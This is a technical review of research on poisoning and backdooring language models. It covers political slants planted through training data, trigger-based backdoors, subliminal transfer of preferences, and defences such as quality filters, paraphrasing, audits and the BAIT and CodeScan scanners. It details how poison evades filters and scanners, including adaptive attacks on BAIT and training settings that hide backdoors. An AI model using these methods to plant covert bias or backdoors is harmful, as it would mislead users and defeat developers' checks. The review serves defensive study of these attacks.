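The gap comes from the choice of questions. With seven mentions of Biden in 52,002 instructions, a random draw of 520 would contain 0.07 on average. A teacher told to be subtly negative about Biden "when appropriate" will usually have no reason to mention him when answering a question about cooking, so most of the poisoned answers were probably ordinary. The attack still had some effect, so the teacher may occasionally have brought Biden up anyway. AutoPoison is better suited to inserting a brand name, which can fit into almost any answer, than to spreading an opinion about one politician.

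### Filtering by quality

The poisoned answers respond to an instruction that has been removed, so they should match their questions slightly less well than clean answers do. Yan and colleagues tried to use this mismatch to remove poisoned examples, with a filter from earlier work on improving training data. ChatGPT rates the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 5, and the developer trains only on the highest-rated examples.

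The filter kept about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples. The table compares how many poisoned examples the filter missed with the loss of quality that each slant caused in the trained model's answers. The counts are approximate because they come from rounded poisoning rates.

| Slant | Drop in answer quality | Poisoned examples left, of 520 | Poisoning rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, OpenAI | 2.6 | 3 | 0.03% |
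| Negative, Biden | 2.0 | 14 | 0.15% |
| Positive, OpenAI | 1.0 | 12 | 0.13% |
| Negative, abortion | 1.0 | 64 | 0.70% |
| Positive, abortion | 0.7 | 83 | 0.90% |
| Positive, Biden | 0.7 | 106 | 1.14% |

Filtering brought the model's sentiment back to about the level of a clean model for the first three attacks, but only weakened the other three. The filter generally worked where the slant made the answers noticeably worse. About 20% of the flattering answers about Biden passed the filter, compared with 18% of the clean data, so their share of the dataset rose.

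That is a serious weakness, because the best poison is the least likely to fail the test. ChatGPT was rating accuracy, and an accurate answer can still include only facts that favor one side. The attacker can also filter the poisoned answers before submitting them. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this. GPT-4o writes each poisoned answer, another model scores how natural it looks, and the attacker keeps the best of up to three attempts. Rating the data helps even less when the poison has no visible slant, as in *Phantom Transfer* (2026).

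The filter also discarded more than 80% of the clean data. Some developers accept this loss because a small set of good examples can be enough for instruction tuning, but those who need to cover a wide range of topics may not.

Yan and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, adding a request for accurate and unbiased answers to every user's input. The request had almost no effect on the slant in Alpaca. But in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it cut the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for the clean model.

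### Larger models

Yan and colleagues found little difference between models with 7 and 13 billion weights when they trained all the weights. For larger models they used LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. These are the shares of negative answers after poisoning.

| Weights | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
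| 7 billion | 33.0% | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| 13 billion | 35.5% | 56.5% | 16.5% |
| 30 billion | 39.0% | 65.5% | 21.0% |
| 65 billion | 40.5% | 72.5% | 28.0% |

Larger models mostly learned more of the slant, but the largest model trained with LoRA only matched the smallest one with all its weights trained (44.5%, 72.0% and 32.0%). The training method can evidently matter as much as a ninefold difference in size.

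Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested the question more thoroughly on 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models again learned more political bias from the same poison, and the trend was statistically significant after five passes over the data. But larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 learned less. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually easy to poison.

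Newer experiments don't show a clear trend with model size. Sun, Suri and colleagues found no consistent effect across 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights. In *ToxScreen*, the attack was about as strong on a model with one billion weights as on one with 70 billion.

### Newer models

Bowen and colleagues mixed 25 to 100 hostile answers about Biden, written by Claude 3 in the manner of a Fox News personality, into sets of 5,000 examples. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for bias. OpenAI's moderation system blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini but allowed the fine-tuned GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The experiment represents a case without an attacker, in which a company trains a model to edit news and fails to notice that its articles about one politician lean one way.

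Among recent attacks, the one by Hughes and colleagues is the most similar to the attack on Biden. They had Claude write negative answers to questions about Elon Musk and fine-tuned six models on them, including Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. In the strongest attack on each model, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed Musk were negative, compared with 0% to 3% for questions that didn't mention him.

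These figures are higher than Alpaca's 44.5%, but they don't show that newer models are easier to slant, because *ToxScreen* trained most of its models on 10% poisoned data, ten times the share in the main Alpaca experiment. The low figure for other questions is also nearly guaranteed, since an answer that never discusses Musk can't count as negative about him. An unpoisoned model's answers to the same questions would be a better baseline, but the main results don't include them.

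*Propaganda AI* (2025) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a lasting negative stance towards one public figure using only 100 poisoned question-answer pairs, but those pairs made up half of the training set.

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, used a task instead of a topic as the trigger and poisoned 25 examples, or 0.25% of the data. In one example, a model that summarizes product reviews recommends a shop called Gibble at the end of a summary. The poisoned model gave biased responses 69.4% of the time on the chosen task, and a smaller model trained on its answers did so 76.9% of the time. By contrast, a summarizer trained on a spun model's output had learned only about half of the slant. Perplexity filters, bias detectors and language-model raters failed to stop the attack.

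Sun, Suri and colleagues mixed ten poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones to try to make models include a particular year, animal, place or name in every poem they wrote. In the most effective setting for each model, 11 of the 12 models included it in more than 70% of their poems, though the average over all settings was 38.8%. The clean examples contained no poems that could have counteracted the poisoned ones. The attack also only had to insert words, which is easier than changing the opinions a model expresses.

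In more than 1,000 tests, Das and colleagues found that topics were generally better than planted trigger words at producing negatively slanted opinions, but neither worked well for positively slanted ones.

The choice of teacher can also limit the attack. Alpaca became about as negative as its teacher, so a teacher that writes only mild criticism would produce weak poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, GPT-4.1 failed to produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, possibly because its safety training kept it from adopting that persona. An attacker could try another teacher, which need not be a leading commercial model. AutoPoison planted a brand name about as well with answers from the open model Llama-2-chat-13B as with those from GPT-3.5.

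## How much poison is needed, and whether data filters remove it

Yan and colleagues biased Alpaca's responses with 520 poisoned examples, or 1% of its training data. If a developer trained on ten times as much clean data, the attacker would need about 5,200 examples if success depends on the poisoned share of the data, but still only 520 if it depends on the number of poisoned examples. Experiments on language models support both possibilities, and which one holds seems to depend on the behavior the attacker wants to plant.

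### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the largest test of how much poison is needed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for making the most of a computing budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

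The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a fixed trigger string. Each poisoned document contained a stretch of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough to plant the behaviour.

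The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column below shows how many documents an attacker would need if success depended on keeping the poisoned share of the training data at 0.0035%.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
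| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

In every row, 250 poisoned examples were enough. A larger training set therefore doesn't weaken this kind of attack, and it gives the attacker more places to plant poison.

The rule also held for a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When many of them fell into the same training step, the attack required slightly more in total, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates.

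Fine-tuning gave the same picture. The researchers trained the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only after a trigger, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. The formula they fitted to the results is

success ≈ 0.86 · n^(−(0.86^β))

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. To reach 50% success, this gives about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in one of 100,000. The share falls from 1.7% to 0.02%. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit about as well, so the exact form means little, but the weak effect of n is plain in the data. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also found over 161 fine-tuning runs that the number decided whether a backdoor took hold, and none did with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data.

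Clean data doesn't help, presumably because it never contains the trigger. Correct translations counteracted the poison in Xu and colleagues' translator, but a model has no correct examples of a made-up trigger string to learn from.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Souly and colleagues measured most of their pre-training backdoors before any of the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a smaller test, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But these examples teach the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted may not have any.

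Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then gave them a full course of later training on clean data. They poisoned the original data to make the models take a harmful action when working as software agents. With a rare trigger string and 0.1% poisoned data, the backdoor survived in the largest model, which took the action at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%, from a single training run.

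So later training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, but 250 poisoned documents aren't always enough to create a strong one. Hu and colleagues used ten times as many documents, with about as many tokens in total, and got a weak effect. The behaviour they tried to implant was harder to learn than producing gibberish, and it had to last through more training.

### A preference hidden in ordinary answers

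In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues found a different rule for a preference that needs no trigger. Their attack grew out of subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In the original experiment, as Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues summarize it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), a "teacher" model is instructed to love owls and writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too, although the data never mentions them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as the student becoming more likely to give the teacher's preference when asked for its own.

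Cloud and colleagues proved a result that partly explains this. If the student starts from the teacher's weights, one small enough training step on any text the teacher generated moves the student towards the teacher. The proof relies on the shared starting weights, and the effect almost disappeared when a Qwen model was trained on text from GPT-4o. This would limit an attacker to victims who use the same base model.

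Draganov and colleagues overcame this limit by using ordinary language. A teacher model with a hidden preference for some entity wrote short answers to Alpaca's everyday instructions, and the researchers discarded every answer that visibly referred to the entity. The remaining answers look harmless, such as one that converts 15 °C to 59 °F.

The experiment used two teachers, four students and four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom). After training, each student answered 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. Students of Gemma-3 named the target 51% of the time on average, and students of GPT-4.1 did so 37% of the time. Students trained on clean answers named it less than 1% of the time.

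Naming a favourite in five words is a narrow test, and it doesn't show that the model would write a more flattering article about Reagan, which is what Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker wanted. Draganov and colleagues also say that the attack works whatever the target, but their own results for 30 public figures were very uneven. In the largest student, a Gemma-3 model with 27 billion weights, mentions of Neil Armstrong rose by 54 percentage points, while mentions of Angela Merkel and Pablo Picasso didn't rise. Only ten of the 30 figures gained more than 10 points, so an attacker with one particular politician in mind might well fail.

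### Why the share matters for a preference

To test whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters, the researchers trained Gemma-3 on mixtures of clean answers and poisoned, pro-Catholic ones. At a constant 40% share of poison, the attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The experiment covered only one target and one student model, so its evidence is much more limited than that of Souly and colleagues.

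The stage of training can't explain the disagreement, because the number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack succeeded in the fine-tuning runs with a trigger. The type of behaviour is a more plausible explanation. A model can learn to produce gibberish after a particular string without changing anything else it does, and clean examples don't counteract this. A general liking presumably comes from a slight bias in every answer, so each clean answer pulls the model back towards its usual preferences. The result would then be like an average of the poisoned and clean examples, which depends on their proportions.

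Yan and colleagues' attack, which targeted responses about Joe Biden, falls between the other two because unbiased examples about Biden weakened it, but Alpaca's data contained very few. Counting the clean examples that contradict the poison may therefore be more useful than counting all clean examples. Nobody has tested this directly across the three kinds of attack.

The type of question in the poisoned data also mattered. Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time when trained on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time when trained on the same number of poisoned answers to more constrained questions. A teacher has more room to express a preference when writing a story than when doing arithmetic.

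Apart from these mixtures, most of the datasets in *Phantom Transfer* were 100% poisoned. Das and colleagues note that an outsider has to keep the poisoning rate low to escape notice, while a malicious model builder can poison everything. Someone who publishes a complete dataset is in a similar position to the builder. A developer could weaken the preference by mixing that dataset with plenty of trusted data, but this would do little against a rare trigger.

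### Filters that try to find the poison

Draganov and colleagues tested their main filters in two versions. In the basic version, the defender knows nothing about the attack. In the informed version, the defender knows the target and how the attacker made the data, which is more than any real defender could expect to know.

The word-frequency filter compares each word's frequency in the suspect data and in a reference dataset, then drops every example containing an unusually common word. Its threshold allows about 5% false alarms. The informed version uses a reference dataset of clean answers in the same short style as the suspect data, so the poison should be the only difference between the two.

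The second filter is a language model, GPT-5.1-mini. It reads up to 1,000 examples, writes a description of anything suspicious, and then checks every example against that description. In the informed version, it gets a full account of the attack instead.

Both filters work on more familiar poison. On a dataset with a nonsense trigger word, the basic versions found every poisoned example. With the stronger GPT-5 as the informed judge, the second filter also found every poisoned example in two datasets that encoded answers to multiple-choice questions in innocent wording, with no false positives. The results on the covert preferences were very different. The detection rates below are ranges across the four targets, and the success rates are averages over 16 students trained on Gemma-3's answers.

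| Defence | Poisoned examples found | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51% |
| Random removal of 10% | – | 56% |
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 52% |
| Word frequency, informed | 4.3–5.4% | 53% |
| Language-model judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 53% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 1.4–5.8% | 48% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | – | 36% |

Attack success rose by five points after random removal. The removal is very unlikely to have helped the attack, so differences of that size are probably noise, and only paraphrasing had a clear effect.

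The filters' detection rates are better evidence of how well they work than the attack's success rates after filtering. The datasets were entirely poisoned, so a filter that found half of the poison would still have left a dataset that was 100% poison. If attack success depends on the share of poisoned examples, it would barely have changed, even though such a filter would be valuable on mixed data. These filters found far less than half. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the informed judge at its best would remove 290 of the 5,000 poisoned examples and, even with no false alarms, reduce the poisoned share from 50% to 48.5%. The basic judge might increase that share, since it flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset and at most 1.2% of a poisoned one.

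The quality filter that Yan and colleagues tried caught slanted answers mainly when the slant had made them worse. A similar filter seems unlikely to do better here, because there is nothing wrong with an answer of 59 °F.

### Clustering and trained classifiers

Four other methods turn each question and its answer into an embedding and search the embeddings for a pattern. Activation clustering sorts the examples into groups and looks for a suspicious group. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and removes examples that lie far along it. SPECTRE is a more robust variant of spectral signatures. Isolation forest splits the data at random and removes points that are separated from the rest after few splits.

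The researchers tried four data filters on GPT-4.1 mini. With no filter, the model named the target 63% of the time on average. The average was 50% after activation clustering, 63% after spectral signatures, 58% after SPECTRE and 57% after isolation forest.

I'd expect little else, given the data.

These methods look for a minority of examples that differs from the majority, but a fully poisoned dataset has no clean majority to compare with. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well they would work on a mix of clean and poisoned data.

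The strongest filter was a small Gemma-3 model that Draganov and colleagues trained on labelled samples to distinguish clean answers from each of the four kinds of poison. They discarded everything it didn't label as clean. It classified only about 40% of new samples correctly, compared with 20% for guessing, but the attacks' average success rate fell from 63% to 32% after filtering. The pro-Stalin preference fell from 65% to 0%, while the preference for the UK fell only from 46% to 36%. Some of the drop may come from the smaller datasets that remained. A real defender also wouldn't have labelled samples of an undiscovered poison.

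A classifier this weak might be more useful for judging whole datasets. Suppose it labels 45% of clean answers as clean, but only 35% of poisoned ones. It would be useless for sorting individual answers, but it would label about 4,500 of 10,000 clean answers as clean, compared with about 3,500 of 10,000 poisoned ones, a gap too large to be chance. The developer could then reject the dataset without knowing which answers were poisoned.

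### Rewriting every answer

Paraphrasing avoids the need to sort poisoned examples from clean ones because it treats every example the same way. When GPT-5.1-mini reworded each answer before training, average attack success fell from 82% to 50% for Reagan and from 63% to 41% for Catholicism, but rose from 34% to 37% for the UK.

Very short answers leave a paraphraser little to change. In one published example, the paraphraser replaced the obviously British "bin liners" with "trash bags", but the preference for the UK survived, so vocabulary of this kind is probably not the main carrier. The mechanism is still unexplained, though Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar links between wording and entities during pre-training. They were confused to find that when they induced the preference by altering the teacher's internal activity, students mostly picked up less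 of it, even though the teacher's answers contained open praise of the target.

The paraphrasing model has to be trustworthy. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) shows that when a model with a hidden preference faithfully paraphrases other text, student models trained on the paraphrases can learn that preference. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when it contradicted the preference. The evidence is limited to cases where the paraphraser and student were the same model, so a developer could lower this risk by paraphrasing with a different one.

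Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, are more optimistic about rewriting. Their method finds harmless examples similar to each training example and gives them to the rewriting model as a guide. They tested it on four chat models with five known backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests. A second test used no trigger, and 2% of its 5,000 training examples were openly malicious. The figures are average attack success rates.

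| Defence | Five backdoors | Malicious examples, no trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples as well | 30.7% | 31.1% |

The improvements given in the abstract, 51% over earlier backdoor defences and 25.7% over other rewriting methods, are relative reductions. Compared with paraphrasing, the gain on backdoors is about ten percentage points, and nearly a third of the attacks still succeed.

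Paraphrasing removed 45% of the attack's success on these backdoors, compared with 29% in *Phantom Transfer*, perhaps because rewording often breaks the link between a specific trigger and a harmful answer. When the attack had no trigger, paraphrasing hardly helped, and on the two Llama models it didn't help at all, because a paraphrase of a harmful answer is still harmful. The guided method did much better there, probably because the harmless examples led the rewriter to change the content.

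Halloran and Bhatt also prove that adding harmless examples makes a harmless rewrite more likely. The proof assumes that a text is either benign or malicious, so it doesn't cover a covert preference, where each answer is benign even before it is rewritten. Their experiments don't include such an attack either. Their method could still disturb the preference by changing more of each answer than a paraphrase does. In their timing test, it added 38.5% to the total running time, and it didn't lower any model's average score on standard benchmarks.

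### Questioning the trained model

A developer who finds nothing suspicious in the data can still examine the model. Draganov and colleagues tried three audits on student models with a preference for Reagan. Petri, an automated tool, has one language model question the student and another score the conversation. A pre-fill audit supplies the first words of an answer, such as a statement about loyalty, and lets the student continue. The simplest audit asks the student directly about its favourite thing, its loyalties and what it should avoid mentioning. GPT-5 judged the answers from the last two audits.

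Petri's default "needs attention" scores failed to distinguish the poisoned models, which scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10, from a clean Gemma-3, which scored 6.4. Direct questions worked much better. The judge then reported a problem in every audit of a poisoned model, compared with 30% of audits of the clean one. But it rarely identified the problem. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of audits of the poisoned GPT-4.1, 30% for the poisoned Gemma-3 and none for the other two poisoned models.

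The researchers then planted a conditional backdoor, meant to make the model favour Catholicism only when the user's message mentions Reagan. They poisoned half of the 50,000 training examples. The backdoor survived the informed judge and paraphrasing, though related phrases about the United States also triggered it to some extent.

| Direct questions: "something is off" | Preference without a trigger | Preference with a trigger |
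|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 10% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 80% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 30% | 10% |

Gemma-3 still looked odd, but the other three models were close to the clean model. No audit of a triggered model mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. However, the clean model used for comparison was always Gemma-3, and a clean GPT-4.1 might have had a different false-alarm rate.

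### Finding a preference nobody has named

Egan and colleagues propose a way to find a subliminal preference without guessing what it is. The developer has the suspect teacher generate data for several tasks and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same base model on each task's data. Each copy's weights change differently depending on the skills its task requires, but if the teacher passes on a preference, the change that preference causes should be nearly the same in every copy.

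The method averages the changes and then divides by how much they vary. If Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S the matrix that describes the variation between tasks, the estimated direction of the preference is proportional to

S⁻¹Δ̄

Suppose three tasks move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the preference and by 2, 6 and 10 along some skill. The average movement is 1 along the preference and 6 along the skill, so the skill dominates. The variances are about 0.0067 and 10.7, so dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the preference and 0.56 for the skill.

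In tests with animal preferences on Qwen2.5-7B, exaggerating the estimated direction made the model mention the animal in unrelated answers, which revealed the preference. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks. The calculation always produces a direction, even if the teacher is clean, so someone has to check what that direction does. The calculation also needs several datasets from one teacher, so a developer with a single poisoned dataset has only one change in the weights to work with.

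## Finding and removing backdoors in a finished model

Someone who downloads a finished model usually gets no training data to inspect and no information about the trigger. They can scan the model before using it, check its output as it is generated, or retrain it to try to erase any backdoor. Researchers designed most of these methods for backdoors with a fixed output, such as a malicious link, so a backdoor that slants the output without fixed wording is harder for them to handle.

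### Searching for the output instead of the trigger

Scanners for classifiers usually take each label in turn and use gradients to look for a short string that makes the model give that label to almost any input. A string that works very well is probably a trigger, but it may also be an ordinary word. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model towards the label "positive" even without an attack.

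A text generator has too many possible outputs for a scanner to try each one, and the trigger is also unknown. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapted five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the output together. Their average ROC-AUC, the chance of scoring a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

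Their own scanner, BAIT, searches only for the planted output, not the trigger. One of their poisoned models was trained to output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." In training, the model learned to write each word of this sentence after the trigger and the words before it. Hardly any clean answer begins "We have kidnapped", so the clean data doesn't teach the model to continue those words differently when the trigger is missing. If a tester supplies the start of the sentence, the model tends to finish it even without the trigger.

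Shen and colleagues also give a proof based on Bayes' rule. If a share ε of the training examples is poisoned, the probability that an answer beginning with the words s is a poisoned one is

ε · P(s | poisoned) / [ε · P(s | poisoned) + (1 − ε) · P(s | clean)]

Suppose 1% of the examples are poisoned, every poisoned answer begins "We have", and one clean answer in 5,000 also does. The formula gives 0.98, so a model that used only the start of the answer would continue with "kidnapped" about 98% of the time.

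The proof doesn't account for the prompt, which a real model also processes and which shows whether the trigger is present. The measurements are better evidence than the proof. Across 20 harmless prompts, the poisoned model gave "kidnapped" an average probability of 0.99 after "We have".

### How BAIT scores a model

BAIT starts the model's answers to 20 harmless prompts with the same token, such as "We". It averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, adds the token with the highest average to every answer, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. It then scores the resulting sentence by the average probability of the chosen tokens. In a clean model, the score is usually low because different prompts call for different continuations. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and flags the model if any sentence scores above 0.9.

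Twenty prompts give only rough averages. In the kidnapping example, "are" had an average probability of 0.26 after "We", while the correct word, "have", had only 0.17. A simple version of the scanner followed "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scored 0.37, so it missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts or more, the average probability of "have" rose to 0.68.

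BAIT therefore looks one word further ahead when several tokens have similar probabilities. After "We have", the word "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, so BAIT chose "have". When the probabilities are spread over many tokens, it abandons that first word to save time.

BAIT needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights, so it would not work on a chat service that returns only finished text. Shen and colleagues poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT gave all three models scores above 0.99 and recovered two of the planted outputs exactly.

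The full test covered 153 clean and poisoned models and six kinds of attack. On the 122 open models in the main comparison, BAIT had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 and found about 99% of the poisoned models. It classified all 20 larger models correctly. A scan in the main comparison took 13 minutes on average, but about 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

BAIT relies on the absence of certain clean examples, which an attacker who knows about it can add. Shen and colleagues scattered words from the planted sentence through harmless answers, so the model learned to follow those words with other text. They had to poison 20% of the data and alter another 20% before BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just below the detection threshold. The attack still succeeded 91% of the time, but the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and the planted output appeared without the trigger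 9% of the time.

Someone who publishes a finished model can alter 40% of its training data. A slightly lower threshold would have caught this model, though, and four clean models in another of the paper's tests scored no higher than 0.57.

### Outputs with no fixed wording

Almost all of the models used to test BAIT had one fixed planted output. In a smaller experiment, Shen and colleagues reworded "Michael! He is the best!" in 10 or 20 ways and put a randomly chosen version in each poisoned example.

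| Poisoned share of data | Versions of the sentence | Attack success | BAIT score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 54% | 0.835 | No |
| 10% | 20 | 49% | 0.528 | No |
| 20% | 10 | 92% | 0.949 | Yes |
| 20% | 20 | 91% | 0.943 | Yes |

Shen and colleagues argue that the attacks BAIT missed did less harm because they were unreliable. But praising a candidate half the time might still be enough for a propagandist. The highest-scoring sentence in each of the two missed models did praise Michael, so a person who read it might have noticed the backdoor even though the score fell short of the threshold.

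These sentences all express one short thought about one man. Critical answers about a politician's health plan and his foreign policy may have no sentence in common, so no single first word would lead to a predictable continuation. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports a similar failure, in which a trigger made Llama-2-7b-Chat comply with harmful requests, each with a different answer, and BAIT classed the model as clean. This result comes from only one model, tested by the people who designed the attack, but BAIT would probably miss a slanted model for the same reason.

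Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed the same regularity that BAIT relies on. A backdoored model generates its target sequence with abnormally high and consistent confidence, which they call "sequence lock". A defence based on sequence lock would presumably miss slanted outputs too.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues describe a different scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Poisoned models tend to memorize their poisoned examples, so the scanner tries to make the model reproduce them. It also looks for the unusual output probabilities and attention patterns that a trigger causes. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the output. But a reproduced example of slanted writing would look like an ordinary question and answer, so it might be hard to recognize as poison.

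### Scanning models that write code

Program code varies more than a fixed sentence but less than freely worded text, because a programmer can write the same security flaw with different file and variable names. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) built CodeScan to handle this variation, and describe it in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. In one of their attacks, the model completes a web application with a function that runs normally and looks reasonable but displays pages without the usual protection, which lets outsiders inject scripts.

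On such models, BAIT can miss real attacks because the changing names lower their scores, and it can flag harmless code that is repetitive enough to score high. After the word "month", for example, a code model may list the months whatever the prompt is. Even when the researchers supplied the correct first token, BAIT recovered the planted code in only 43% of 84 poisoned models.

CodeScan also tries each vocabulary token as the start of an answer to 20 harmless prompts, but it compares structure instead of wording:

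1. It lets the model complete all 20 answers.
2. It converts each line into a syntax tree and replaces names and values with placeholders.
3. It groups the answers line by line and looks for a structure that clearly dominates.
4. It asks a language model, GPT-5-mini, whether the shared code contains the security flaw in question.

CodeScan needs only the generated text, so it requires less access than BAIT. Yan, Arora and colleagues tested it on 117 models, mostly with 7 billion weights, covering three kinds of flaw. CodeScan's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.97, 1.00 and 0.98 for the three kinds, compared with 0.24, 0.06 and 0.22 for BAIT. CodeScan wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models, while BAIT wrongly flagged 19.

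Most of CodeScan's accuracy seems to come from the language model. When the researchers skipped the structural comparison and had GPT-5-mini examine every set of answers, the F1 scores were still 0.91, 0.98 and 0.98. The comparison mainly saves time, cutting the average scan from almost three hours to about one.

CodeScan requires the defender to name each kind of flaw in advance and supply suitable prompts, so a model with an unlisted flaw would pass. It is also less reliable when a flaw's structure varies. When one trigger led to three differently built versions of the same flaw, CodeScan missed one of them, although the attack itself rarely worked.

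The researchers didn't test slanted prose, which has no syntax tree that stays the same when the words change. A scanner could still check a list of named subjects one at a time, using a sentiment classifier instead of the security check. Like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's similar detector for spun summarizers, it could miss a backdoor if the list omits the name that triggers it.

### When attackers train harder or more lightly

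A detector's score also depends on how the test models were made. Benchmark builders usually train backdoors with ordinary settings, but an attacker can choose settings that make a backdoor harder to find. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews and hate speech.

| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | When training stopped |
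|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | At 70% attack success |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | At 70% attack success |

The experiments covered three kinds of trigger and three detectors. Two of the detectors search for the trigger, and the third is a classifier trained to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On a standard benchmark, the three detectors had caught between 69% and 81% of backdoored models. In the new tests, both aggressive and conservative training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one of these, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to zero.

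The two strategies work for different reasons. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger activates the backdoor, so a search gets no signal when it is close. The weights also move far from those in the weight classifier's training examples. After conservative training, a search can find the trigger but may not flag it, because the detectors rely on a low loss and the trigger's loss can be high. In one case it was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training.

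These were all classifiers with a fixed wrong label, so the results don't transfer directly to scanners for text generators. On one code model and one flaw, Yan, Arora and colleagues found that CodeScan could recover the planted code even at poisoning rates too low for the attack to work reliably. That attacker therefore couldn't evade the scanner by poisoning lightly and still have a reliable attack. But BAIT failed on reworded praise at the lower of two poisoning rates, so light poisoning may help an attacker whose output varies.

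### Checking each word against a second model

CleanGen runs while the model generates text, and it can be used without first determining whether the model has a backdoor. It replaces any token that the suspect model makes at least 20 times as likely as a reference model does. In the invented example below, both models are describing a politician's record.

| Proposed word | Suspect model | Reference model | Ratio | Result |
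|---|---|---|---|---|
| disastrous | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | Replaced |
| disappointing | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | Kept |

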